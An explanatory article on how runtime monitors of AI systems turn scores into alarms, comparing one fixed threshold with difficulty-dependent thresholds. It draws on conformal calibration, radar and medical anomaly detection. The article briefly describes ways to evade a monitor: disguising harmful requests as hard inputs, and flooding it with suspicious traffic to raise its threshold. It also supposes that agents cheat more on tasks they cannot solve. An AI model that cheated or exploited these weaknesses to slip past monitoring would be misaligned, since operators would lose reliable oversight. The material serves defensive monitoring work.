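# Fixed and difficulty-dependent alarm thresholds for monitoring AI systems

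## How a monitor's score becomes an alarm

A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI system's work while the system is in use. It gives each output or action a number, the monitor score, and raises an alarm when that number passes a limit, the threshold. An alarm may stop the system partway through an answer, or send the case to a slower, more capable checker or a human reviewer. Developers run monitors because training and testing before release cannot cover every prompt users will type.

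The choice of threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts harmless work and how often it lets harm through. The simplest option is to use the same threshold for all inputs. But harmless work on a hard input can look more suspicious than harmless work on an easy one, and it is not obvious whether the threshold should vary with difficulty to account for this.

### Where the score comes from

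One common source of scores is a safety classifier, a model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier called Llama Guard, turn by turn, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers. They raised an alarm when the classifier's probability that the conversation was safe fell too low. Subtracting that probability from one gives a score that is higher for more suspicious conversations, which is more natural for an alarm.

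A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which take their input from a single layer near the middle of the model, outperformed language models used as monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the roughly 8% of cases with uncertain, middle-range scores to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars on that result are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the user is still receiving it. The scores are smoothed so that one odd token does not set off the alarm.

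The remaining source is a process reward model, a verifier trained to judge whether each step of a worked solution is correct. A low rating counts as suspicious. Schirmer and colleagues applied one to solutions of mathematics problems. A "harmful" case is whatever the operator wants the monitor to catch, and in this experiment it was any solution with a wrong final answer.

Scores vary widely in quality. In the same mathematics experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the solving model's confidence in its least certain token at each step. With a false-alarm target near 30%, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors using the model's confidence caught about half.

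Researchers usually judge a score by how well it ranks cases. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Gao (2026) showed this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts at a task. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten and set a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's instructions.

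### The two errors, and what reviewers see

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that don't, and its detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so an operator can't reduce both without changing how the monitor scores cases.

Both rates depend on what counts as a case. An operator might count at most one alarm per token, reasoning step, response or whole task. The operator has to choose this alarm unit before interpreting either rate, because a long task gives the monitor many chances to raise an alarm.

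The people who review alarms care about a third number, precision, which is the share of alarms that concern a harmful case. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone has looked at a score. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of harmful outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one output in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 outputs contain 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 80 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 7%. If one output in ten were harmful, the same monitor with the same threshold would have a precision of about 90%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show why this matters in fraud detection, where somebody has to review each flagged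 transaction and perhaps ring the customer, so the share of alarms that are false determines how much of that effort is wasted.

### Reading a threshold off past cases

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most α needs to know how high harmless cases tend to score. The standard method is split conformal calibration, which is useful because it doesn't require a model of how the scores are distributed. It comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others founded in the late 1990s. The split version dates from 2002.

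Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for alarms. The operator collects n harmless past cases that played no part in training the monitor. These are the calibration set. The operator scores them, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes as the threshold the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

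where the brackets mean "round up". With 199 harmless scores and a target of 5%, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The 190th smallest score becomes the threshold, and any new case that scores above it triggers an alarm.

This works because, if the new case is harmless and comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of happening. The proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) generalizes this count in a few lines. Tied scores can only lower the false-alarm rate.

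A calibration set can be too small for the target false alarm rate. With 18 scores and a target of 5%, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. The convention is then to set the threshold at infinity, which meets the target because the monitor never raises an alarm.

The phrase "comes from the same source" is shorthand for an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a set of cases as exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this, and so do names drawn from a hat without putting them back. Traffic from last spring and traffic from this autumn may well not be exchangeable. On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao had set to keep false alarms under 10% produced rates between 18.7%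 and 20% on the test cases. By Gao's calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the probe's less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration cases almost certainly differed systematically from the test cases. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine model updates also shifted the false-alarm rate at an unchanged threshold, while AUROC hardly moved.

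When exchangeability does hold, the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. A monitor that produced random numbers would still keep to a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would catch very little. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and the model caught 70% of the toxic comments. Its mistakes included flagging an Italian editor's complaint that the site was supposed to be a free encyclopedia and missing an insult in French.

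Operators can also set the threshold using harmful cases instead of harmless ones, which limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues did this too, and the miss rate stayed within its target. This method requires labelled harmful cases, and the precision of the result depends on how many the operator has. Collecting more harmless traffic doesn't improve it.

### What the guarantee averages over

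The 5% in this procedure is an average, and it averages over two things.

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. A different 199 cases would have given a slightly different threshold. Bates and colleagues point out that an average offers little reassurance to a company that has paid for one expensive data set and has to use it. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give can be used to calculate the spread. After calibrating on 199 cases with a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky operator could easily have a rate of 7%. More data reduces this error. Stricter versions of the procedure hold for all but a small chosen share of calibration sets, but they require a more conservative threshold.

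The bound on the error rate is also an average over all the traffic, and collecting more calibration data of the same kind doesn't change that. A bound on an error rate averaged over all cases is called a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee is a bound that holds within each part of the traffic, or even for each kind of input. A method can meet a marginal guarantee and still fail on every case in one part of the traffic. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a method that is always right about A and always wrong about B. The method is right 90% of the time overall, so it meets a 90% marginal guarantee. Similarly, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate could raise no alarms on nine-tenths of its harmless traffic and an alarm on every case in the remaining tenth.

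Real monitors' false alarms can also be concentrated in one type of task, although the evidence from AgentDojo is slight. Gao tested a monitor there that used only the visible text of the agent's work. At the 5% setting, its false-alarm rate was 2.67% over all harmless cases, which is within the limit, but 14.29% among tasks set in the messaging application Slack. There were only two false alarms among the 75 harmless cases, both in Slack, so the results cannot establish a stable rate for Slack tasks. They do show that a low overall rate can include a much higher rate for one type of task.

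### An example with easy and hard inputs

One way to divide the traffic is by difficulty, which here means how likely the monitored AI system is to fail on an input, or some measurable proxy for that. Each part, such as hard coding tasks, is called a stratum. Harmless work might well score higher in a hard stratum than in an easy one, because an agent stuck on a bug may try odd workarounds or undo its own changes, and a monitor could mistake some of this for misbehavior.

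Invented numbers make the consequences easy to follow. Take 100,000 harmless outputs, of which 90,000 are responses to easy inputs and 10,000 to hard ones. The scores on easy inputs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores on hard inputs follow the same curve moved up by one, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1% overall and uses one fixed threshold t. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, t has to satisfy

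0.9 × P(Z > t) + 0.1 × P(Z > t − 1) = 0.01

which gives t ≈ 2.59. A large calibration set drawn from this mixture would lead to nearly the same number. The threshold sits 2.59 standard deviations above the average easy score but only 1.59 above the average hard one, and the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly over that stretch.

| Harmless traffic | Outputs | Mean score | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
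|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 90,000 | 0 | about 0.5% | about 440 |
| Hard inputs | 10,000 | 1 | about 5.6% | about 560 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1% | about 1,000 |

Hard inputs make up 10% of the harmless traffic but about 56% of the false alarms. A harmless output on a hard input is more than eleven times as likely to trigger an alarm as one on an easy input. The monitor meets the operator's target of a 1% false-alarm rate overall, but its rate on hard inputs is 5.6%, so people who mostly submit hard problems get far more false alarms than the target suggests.

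Whether that calls for a remedy depends partly on what happens to the harmful cases, which the example has so far left out and which any change of threshold would also affect. The question is whether a monitor should apply the same threshold to all its traffic or take account of how hard the input is and the context it comes from. There are three main positions:

- Keep one fixed threshold for all traffic, and accept that false alarms will fall more heavily on some inputs than on others.
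- Use conditional thresholds, which vary with difficulty or context, so that a chosen error rate comes out about the same in each stratum.
- Correct the score, by removing the part of it that reflects difficulty and not harm, and then apply one threshold to what remains.

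## The case for one fixed threshold

Someone can admit that a single threshold produces more false alarms on hard inputs and still favor it, mostly for practical reasons. One number is easy to audit, every labelled case helps to set it, and it needs no second model to judge difficulty. Another argument, drawn from research on courts and lending, is that fairness requires treating two cases with the same score the same way.

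### Simplicity and pooled data

*Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security detector for language models, describes a threshold that outsiders can audit. The developers used one threshold for every data set, seeking the best balance of precision and detection while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. According to operators, users start to ignore or bypass a detector when false alarms exceed roughly that rate. The developers published the threshold, so anyone with the scores and labels can recompute the error rates. An auditor of difficulty-dependent thresholds would also need the rule that sorts inputs into easy and hard, and would have to test that rule separately.

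A shared operating point also makes monitors comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compares how many attacks get through. A probe combined with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than a group of classifiers that needed more compute. If each context had its own threshold, researchers would have had to match the systems context by context before comparing them.

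An operator who uses one threshold can set it with all the labelled cases, which matters because they are scarce. If the operator splits the calibration set into ten groups, each threshold is based on about a tenth of the data, and some groups may have too few cases for a usable threshold. To be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate under 10%, Gao needed at least 29 harmless calibration cases per threshold. Gao had 100 across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, which was enough for one threshold, but separate thresholds for all four groups would have needed at least 116.

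A conditional threshold also needs a way to measure how hard an input is. If another model does this, its mistakes move the threshold, and an attacker may try to disguise a harmful request as an input that gets a lenient threshold. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a single threshold adds almost no computation. It also doesn't require calibration data covering outputs of every length, unlike a monitor with a separate model for each step.

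### The same score, the same treatment

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) works out which rule for detaining defendants before trial does the most good overall. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the burden of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant has an expected net benefit of p − c, so the total benefit is greatest if judges detain everyone whose p is at least c and release everyone else. Under this rule, everyone is "held to the same standard", regardless of race. Equalizing false-alarm rates between races generally requires a different threshold for each race, which reduces the total benefit.

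*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls this idea single-threshold fairness. The best threshold depends only on the harms and benefits, so the same threshold is best within every group.

For a monitor, p is the probability that an output is harmful, and c is the cost of an alarm relative to the harm it would prevent. If a review costs a fiftieth as much as a harmful output, the operator should review every output with at least a 2% chance of being harmful, whether the task was easy or hard. Harmless work on hard tasks might still get more false alarms, but only because more of it would be difficult to distinguish from harmful work.

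This argument works only if equal scores mean equal probabilities of harm, which may not be true of raw monitor scores. In the invented example from the previous section, harmless scores averaged 0 on easy inputs and 1 on hard ones, and the shared threshold was 2.59. Suppose harmful outputs score two points higher than harmless ones on average, with the same spread, and 1% of outputs are harmful on both easy and hard inputs. An output that scores exactly 2.59 then has about a 20% chance of being harmful if the input was easy, but only about a 3% chance if it was hard. The two probabilities would match if about 7% of outputs on hard inputs were harmful instead of 1%. So whether one threshold on the raw score is right depends partly on how much more common harm is on hard inputs, which can't be determined from the scores of harmless cases.

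The argument also depends on false alarms being equally bad everywhere. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses an error measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a "hard negative", a harmless request about cybersecurity that resembles an attack. The developers still use one threshold for all traffic. At that threshold, the probe they selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of hard negatives spread over several turns. They consider occasional false alarms on hard negatives acceptable. Taken literally, though, their weights would probably justify an even lower threshold for security questions, because a false alarm there counts for so little. It can make sense to vary the threshold when some false alarms matter more than others, but here that would make the false-alarm rates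 even less equal.

### Conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues tested two rules for setting a single threshold. Both count alarms per whole output, such as a worked solution or a conversation. The monitor compares the score at every step with the same threshold and raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds it. A harmless output therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the operator needs only the highest score from each past output to set the threshold.

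The first rule, conformal risk control, keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below a target ε. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it to extend conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a harmless output triggers an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n harmless calibration outputs, in other words the share of them that a given threshold would flag. The operator takes the lowest threshold for which

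n/(n + 1) × empirical risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Suppose an operator has 39 harmless conversations and a target of 10%. The five highest peak scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.74 would flag the three conversations above it, so the left-hand side is 39/40 × 3/39 + 1/40 = 4/40, which is exactly 10%. A threshold of 0.70 would flag four and give 5/40, or 12.5%, so the operator uses 0.74.

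The rule adds 1/(n + 1) because the next conversation's score isn't known yet, so that conversation is counted as a false alarm in advance. Suppose the operator could see all 40 conversations, including the new one, and chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 10% of them. By the ranking argument from the previous section, the new conversation would have at most a 10% chance of raising an alarm. The real threshold is never lower than this hypothetical one, because it is set as if the new conversation were a false alarm, so it can't produce more false alarms.

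For yes-or-no losses, conformal risk control gives the same threshold as split conformal calibration. With 39 scores and a 10% target, the formula from the previous section gives position ⌈40 × 0.9⌉ = 36, and the 36th smallest score is 0.74. Conformal risk control also allows graded losses, such as the minutes of work that a false alarm interrupts, as long as the loss has a known maximum and never increases when the threshold rises. A combined loss from false alarms and misses doesn't meet the last condition, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A threshold that minimizes such a total, like the one for the Gemini probes, therefore doesn't have the guarantee that conformal risk control provides.

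With graded losses, the rule can be more cautious than necessary. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, calculate how much of the permitted loss the rule leaves unused and redistribute it without weakening the guarantee. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% loss limit, this raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the number of candidate labels in the model's answers by about 17%. A monitor with yes-or-no losses would gain little because, unless scores tie, rounding leaves less than one false alarm per n + 1 cases unused.

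### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The second rule, from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), protects against an unlucky calibration set. For each possible threshold, the operator computes an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The operator then takes the lowest threshold whose bound is at most the target ε. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold is at most ε, also with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires independent draws from one population, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

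The simplest bound is

empirical risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 harmless calibration cases, a target of 5% and δ = 10%, the second term is about 3.4 percentage points, so the threshold can flag only 16 of the 1,000 cases. Bates and colleagues give this formula as an illustration and recommend sharper ones. Schirmer and colleagues used one of these, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow 37 here. For yes-or-no losses, Bates and colleagues advise always using an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which would allow 40. Conformal risk control would allow 49. The extra confidence therefore reduces detection somewhat, and the bound Schirmer and colleagues used reduces it slightly more than necessary.

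### Tests against a more complex monitor

Schirmer and colleagues compared both rules with the e-valuator, a monitor that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) introduced in *E-valuator*. A fixed threshold on the raw score tests each score separately, while the e-valuator uses all the scores so far. After each step, it estimates how probable those scores would be in an output that will fail, and divides this by how probable they would be in one that will succeed. It makes this estimate with a small classifier for each step, trained on calibration data. The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a limit.

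If the ratios were exact, a limit of 1/ε would keep the false-alarm rate at or below ε however long the output ran. Because the ratios are only estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues also calibrate the limit on held-out successful outputs. Schirmer and colleagues tested the e-valuator with each kind of limit. Each limit is the same for all traffic, so these experiments compare a raw score with a learned one and don't test difficulty-dependent thresholds.

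The first experiment used mathematics problems from a collection called MATH. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them correctly and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors had to flag wrong solutions using the process reward model's ratings. Both single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within their targets, but the e-valuator with the 1/ε limit exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Sadhuka and colleagues saw similar overruns in their own tests of a variant of that limit, and thought errors in the estimated ratios were the likely cause. This is some evidence that a second model adds a new way to fail.

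At low targets, the e-valuator with the 1/ε limit caught the most wrong solutions, but it also raised too many false alarms. The e-valuator with the calibrated limit caught about as many wrong solutions as the upper-confidence-bound rule. Conformal risk control, which is less cautious, caught more than the upper-confidence-bound rule.

The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution, while the e-valuators took much longer. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the average delay includes only the wrong solutions that a monitor caught. A monitor that also catches mistakes that appear late will therefore seem slower.

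Two more experiments tested monitors on harmful content. One used Llama Guard's scores on the conversations from the previous section, which come from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The other used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with scores from a small model trained on similar data to detect harm token by token. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets. The e-valuator with the calibrated limit had the highest detection rate on the red-teaming conversations, while the single thresholds had the highest on FineHarm. The single thresholds again raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

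The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these monitors. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard had no training for that specific task. The large drop in detection described in the previous section, when Mistral's own token confidence replaced the process reward model, affected all four monitors. An operator with limited time might do better to improve the score than to replace the threshold with a more elaborate one.

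Sadhuka and colleagues had earlier obtained much worse results for a single calibrated threshold. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a false-alarm target of 40%, the threshold caught 36% of failures and the e-valuator caught 78%. But the threshold's false-alarm rate was only 12%, compared with 31% for the e-valuator, so part of the gap probably arose because the threshold raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Tied scores may explain its low false-alarm rate. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text, and language models tend to favor round numbers. If many outputs share a score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none.

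Ties are less likely to explain the results of Sadhuka and colleagues on MATH, where a process reward model produced the scores. With a 30% target, the e-valuator stopped failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while every competing method took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite ordering on the same benchmark. The two teams used different solving models and reward models, and Schirmer and colleagues measured delay as a share of the solution rather than in steps. It is therefore unclear which monitor would be faster in a new setting.

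### What the experiments did not test

Schirmer and colleagues showed that one threshold can keep the overall false-alarm rate within its target. They did not report the rate by difficulty, although MATH labels each problem with a level from 1 to 5, so their results don't show whether correct solutions to the hardest problems triggered far more alarms than correct solutions to the easiest ones.

The comparison between Claude and Mistral doesn't settle this either. A harmless case in this experiment is a correct solution, and Mistral presumably solved mostly easy problems. There were probably few correct solutions to hard problems, so Mistral's false-alarm rate is weak evidence about them.

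An operator can check for uneven false alarms while keeping a single threshold. *Gate AI* did this by finding, for each source of traffic, the threshold that would meet the target false-alarm rate on that source alone. The shared threshold should work well everywhere if these thresholds are close together, but if they are far apart, it will miss the target rate on some sources. In the invented example, a 1% false-alarm rate would need a threshold of 2.33 on easy inputs and 3.33 on hard ones, while the shared threshold is 2.59.

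Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. The verifier's score may depend systematically on the step, which would make a constant threshold too strict at some steps and too lenient at others. They suggest calibrating a threshold for each step as future work. Hard problems often take more steps to solve, so this dependence could also make false alarms more common on them.

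## The case for thresholds that depend on difficulty or context

If a constant threshold is too strict for some inputs and too lenient for others, an operator could use different thresholds for different inputs. Supporters of conditional thresholds argue that a monitor score is hard to interpret without knowing how harmless work of the same kind usually scores. They would set the threshold for each input at a conditional quantile. With a false-alarm target of 1%, this is the score that 99% of harmless cases with the same features stay below.

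Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, make the general argument for anomaly detection, the search for observations that depart from normal behavior. An elevated heart rate is normal during exercise but may be a medical emergency at rest, so a doctor can't interpret the number without knowing what the patient was doing. Each context c has its own distribution of normal observations, p(x | c). A detector that ignores context compares every observation with the mixture

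p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

and can go wrong in two ways. It may miss an observation that is rare in its own context but common in the mixture, and it may flag one that is common in its own context but rare in the mixture.

Both mistakes occur in the running example, where harmless scores average 0 on easy inputs and 1 on hard ones, and the fixed threshold is 2.59. A score of 2.45 on an easy input raises no alarm, although only 0.7% of harmless outputs on easy inputs score higher. A score of 3 on a hard input raises an alarm, although 2.3% of harmless outputs on hard inputs score higher. The fixed threshold therefore flags the score that is less unusual for inputs of its difficulty.

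An operator can't identify the contexts from the pooled data alone, because many different sets of contexts could produce the same mixture. The operator has to observe the context or infer it from other evidence. Wilkinghoff and colleagues also reject comparing an observation with every possible context instead of determining which one applies. For example, a guard on patrol in a museum at night and an intruder may look the same on camera. A detector that uses the context in which the person looks most normal will miss the intruder, while one that uses the context in which the person looks least normal will flag the guard.

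### Constant false-alarm rates in radar

Radar engineers have set thresholds relative to local conditions since the 1960s. A radar divides the area it scans into cells and measures the power returned from each. Even a cell with no target returns some power, and this noise varies from place to place. In the simplest model, noise power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/μ). A false-alarm rate of P then requires a threshold of −ln P times the mean noise, or about 6.9 times for P = 0.001.

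A fixed threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the engineer has estimated the mean noise correctly. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, the actual rate is the intended rate raised to the power of the assumed noise divided by the actual noise. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, a rate of 0.1% becomes about 3.2%.

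The remedy is to estimate the noise from the cells around the one under test. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, traces this idea to a 1968 paper by Finn and Johnson. In the most common version, cell averaging, the detector adds up the power in N neighboring cells to get a total Z, and raises an alarm if the power in the tested cell exceeds T × Z. For a given Z, noise alone does this with probability e^(−TZ/μ). Averaging over all the values that Z might take gives

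P = (1 + T)^(−N)

The mean noise μ has dropped out, so the same T gives the same false-alarm rate over a calm sea and a rough one. Solving for T and multiplying by N expresses the threshold as a multiple of the neighbors' average power:

N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

Engineers still use this formula, for example in *Fourth-Order Co-Channel Interference-Aware OFDM-ISAC Sensing in Cluttered Environments* (2026). With 16 neighbors and P = 0.001, the multiple is about 8.6.

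This is higher than the 6.9 that would be enough if the engineer knew the noise level exactly, because an average of 16 cells is sometimes too low by chance. The higher threshold also misses more targets. For a target whose average echo is 20 times as strong as the noise and fluctuates from look to look, Purdue's formulas give a detection rate of 72% if the noise level is known, 67% if it is estimated from 16 cells, and 45% if it is estimated from four. The same trade-off applies to a monitor that estimates what is normal from a handful of similar cases.

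Cell averaging can also miss a target when another is nearby, a weakness that TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* calls target masking. Suppose the noise averages 1 and one of the 16 neighboring cells contains a second target with a power of 50. The neighbors' average rises to about 4, and the threshold rises from 8.6 to about 35. A target with a power of 21, which would normally have set off the alarm easily, is now missed. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) lists the assumption of at most one target in the window as one of the method's main limitations.

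One solution is to sort the neighbors and base the threshold on a value at a chosen rank, such as the second largest, instead of the average. A single strong target then has much less influence. In Weinberg's simulations with 32 neighbors, a strong second target reduced detection less with this version than with cell averaging, but detection was slightly lower without a second target. Neither version works well where the noise level changes abruptly. As the window moves from quiet water into rough water, the false-alarm rate first falls below the intended level because some of the neighbors are noisier than the tested cell. It then jumps above that level once the tested cell is in rough water while many of its neighbors are still in quiet water.

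A monitor could be open to masking if it used recent unlabelled traffic as its baseline. Harmful outputs in that traffic would raise the threshold and hide other harmful outputs. An attacker might send a stream of suspicious requests to raise the threshold deliberately. Calibrating on cases that reviewers have confirmed to be harmless avoids most of the problem.

The radar formula also requires the noise to follow the assumed distribution. Weinberg describes how radars with finer resolution picked up sea clutter whose distribution had a longer tail, which caused older detectors to miss their target false-alarm rate or lose too much detection performance. Monitor scores have no standard distribution, so methods for monitors need to work without assuming one.

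### Contextual anomaly detection

Contextual (or conditional) anomaly detection applies the same idea to data in general. Song, Wu and colleagues started this line of work in machine learning with *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (2007), because people soon stop using software that reports too many unremarkable cases.

Contextual anomaly detection divides the variables that describe a case into two groups. Behavioral variables are those that might be abnormal, and contextual variables affect what is normal for them. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the aorta, the body's main artery, which can be dangerous if it widens. Its normal diameter depends on a patient's age, sex, height and weight. A cardiologist wants to know whether the diameter is unusual for such a patient, and doesn't want an alert just because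 the patient is short. Growth charts work the same way, comparing a child's height with that of other children of the same age and sex.

The usual measure in medicine is the Z-score,

Z = (y − f(x)) / S

where y is the measurement, f(x) is the value that a model predicts from the context, and S is the typical size of the prediction error. Doctors often treat a Z-score above 2 as abnormal. Because S is the same for everyone, the Z-score understates how unusual a value is in contexts where normal values vary little, and overstates it where they vary a lot. Bindini and colleagues therefore estimate the spread separately for each context. Another method they describe, QCAD, estimates the conditional quantiles directly, so it doesn't need normal values to follow a bell curve. The same could matter for a monitor if scores on hard inputs were more spread out as well as higher.

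A contextual method also has to avoid treating a rare context as abnormal behavior. Bindini and colleagues simulated the heights of girls of different ages, with few older girls in the training data. An ordinary anomaly detector flagged older girls just because they were rare, and missed girls who were much too tall or short for their age. Hard tasks may be similarly rare in a monitor's data without being any more suspicious. Their method gives an interval around each anomaly score, which widens where the data are thin, so the method can abstain when a score is too uncertain. A monitor could do the same and send those cases to a reviewer.

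The definition that Bindini and colleagues give requires that contextual variables not themselves be signs of an anomaly. Height meets this condition for the aorta, but difficulty may not meet it for an AI system. If agents cheat more often on tasks they can't solve honestly, then a task's difficulty is some evidence of harm, and a threshold based only on what is normal for hard tasks ignores that evidence.

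### Separate calibration for each group

The simplest modern method sorts the harmless calibration cases into groups and calculates a threshold for each group from its own cases. Researchers call it Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. The name comes from an early working paper, *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, by Vovk, Lindsay and colleagues.

Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a paper that first appeared in 2012, sets out the procedure. A rule assigns each case to a category. The operator then compares a new case only with calibration cases in its own category. Let k be the number of harmless cases in that category that score at least as high as the new case, and let m be the total number of harmless cases there. The monitor raises an alarm if

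(k + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

Conditional thresholds apply the split conformal procedure to one category at a time. The original procedure is already a simple case of Mondrian calibration, because it divides cases into harmless and harmful and calibrates only on the harmless ones. Conditional thresholds also divide the harmless cases into categories.

In the running example, calibrating separately on plenty of data would give thresholds of about 2.33 for easy inputs and 3.33 for hard ones. The table compares these with the fixed threshold on 100,000 harmless outputs. It also shows detection rates, assuming as before that harmful outputs score two points higher than harmless ones on average and that 1% of outputs are harmful for easy and hard inputs alike.

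| | Fixed threshold (2.59) | Separate thresholds (2.33 and 3.33) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on easy inputs | about 440 | 900 |
| False alarms on hard inputs | about 560 | 100 |
| Detection rate on easy inputs | 28% | 37% |
| Detection rate on hard inputs | 66% | 37% |
| Detection rate overall | 32% | 37% |

The separate thresholds catch more harmful outputs overall, with the same total number of false alarms. They do this by moving alarms from hard inputs, where harmless outputs often score high, to easy inputs, where a high score is better evidence of harm. However, the monitor then misses far more of the harmful outputs on hard inputs.

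The overall gain also depends on harm being equally common in both groups. If 7% of outputs on hard inputs were harmful, there would be about 910 harmful outputs on easy inputs and 750 on hard ones. The fixed threshold would catch about 750 of these 1,660 harmful outputs, and the separate thresholds about 620.

Vovk proves that if the cases are exchangeable, separate calibration keeps the error rate within each category to at most α, however few cases the category has and however the scores are distributed. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) extends the result to graded losses by applying conformal risk control within each group. It allows a different target for each group, so an operator could accept 2% false alarms on security questions and 0.5% on everything else.

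The guarantee is still an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, and splitting the cases by difficulty makes each set smaller. Suppose the operator in the running example has 1,000 harmless cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. For a 1% target, the easy threshold is the 892nd smallest easy score, and the hard threshold is the highest hard score. Because the hard threshold depends on one extreme case, it varies a lot from sample to sample, and the true false-alarm rate on hard inputs has about a 13% chance of exceeding 2%. With fewer than 99 hard cases, the monitor would never raise an alarm on a hard input.

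The guarantee also does not cover differences within a group. If "hard" includes both moderately hard and nearly impossible tasks, most of the false alarms may occur on the nearly impossible ones. Dividing tasks into more groups reduces the problem but leaves fewer cases in each.

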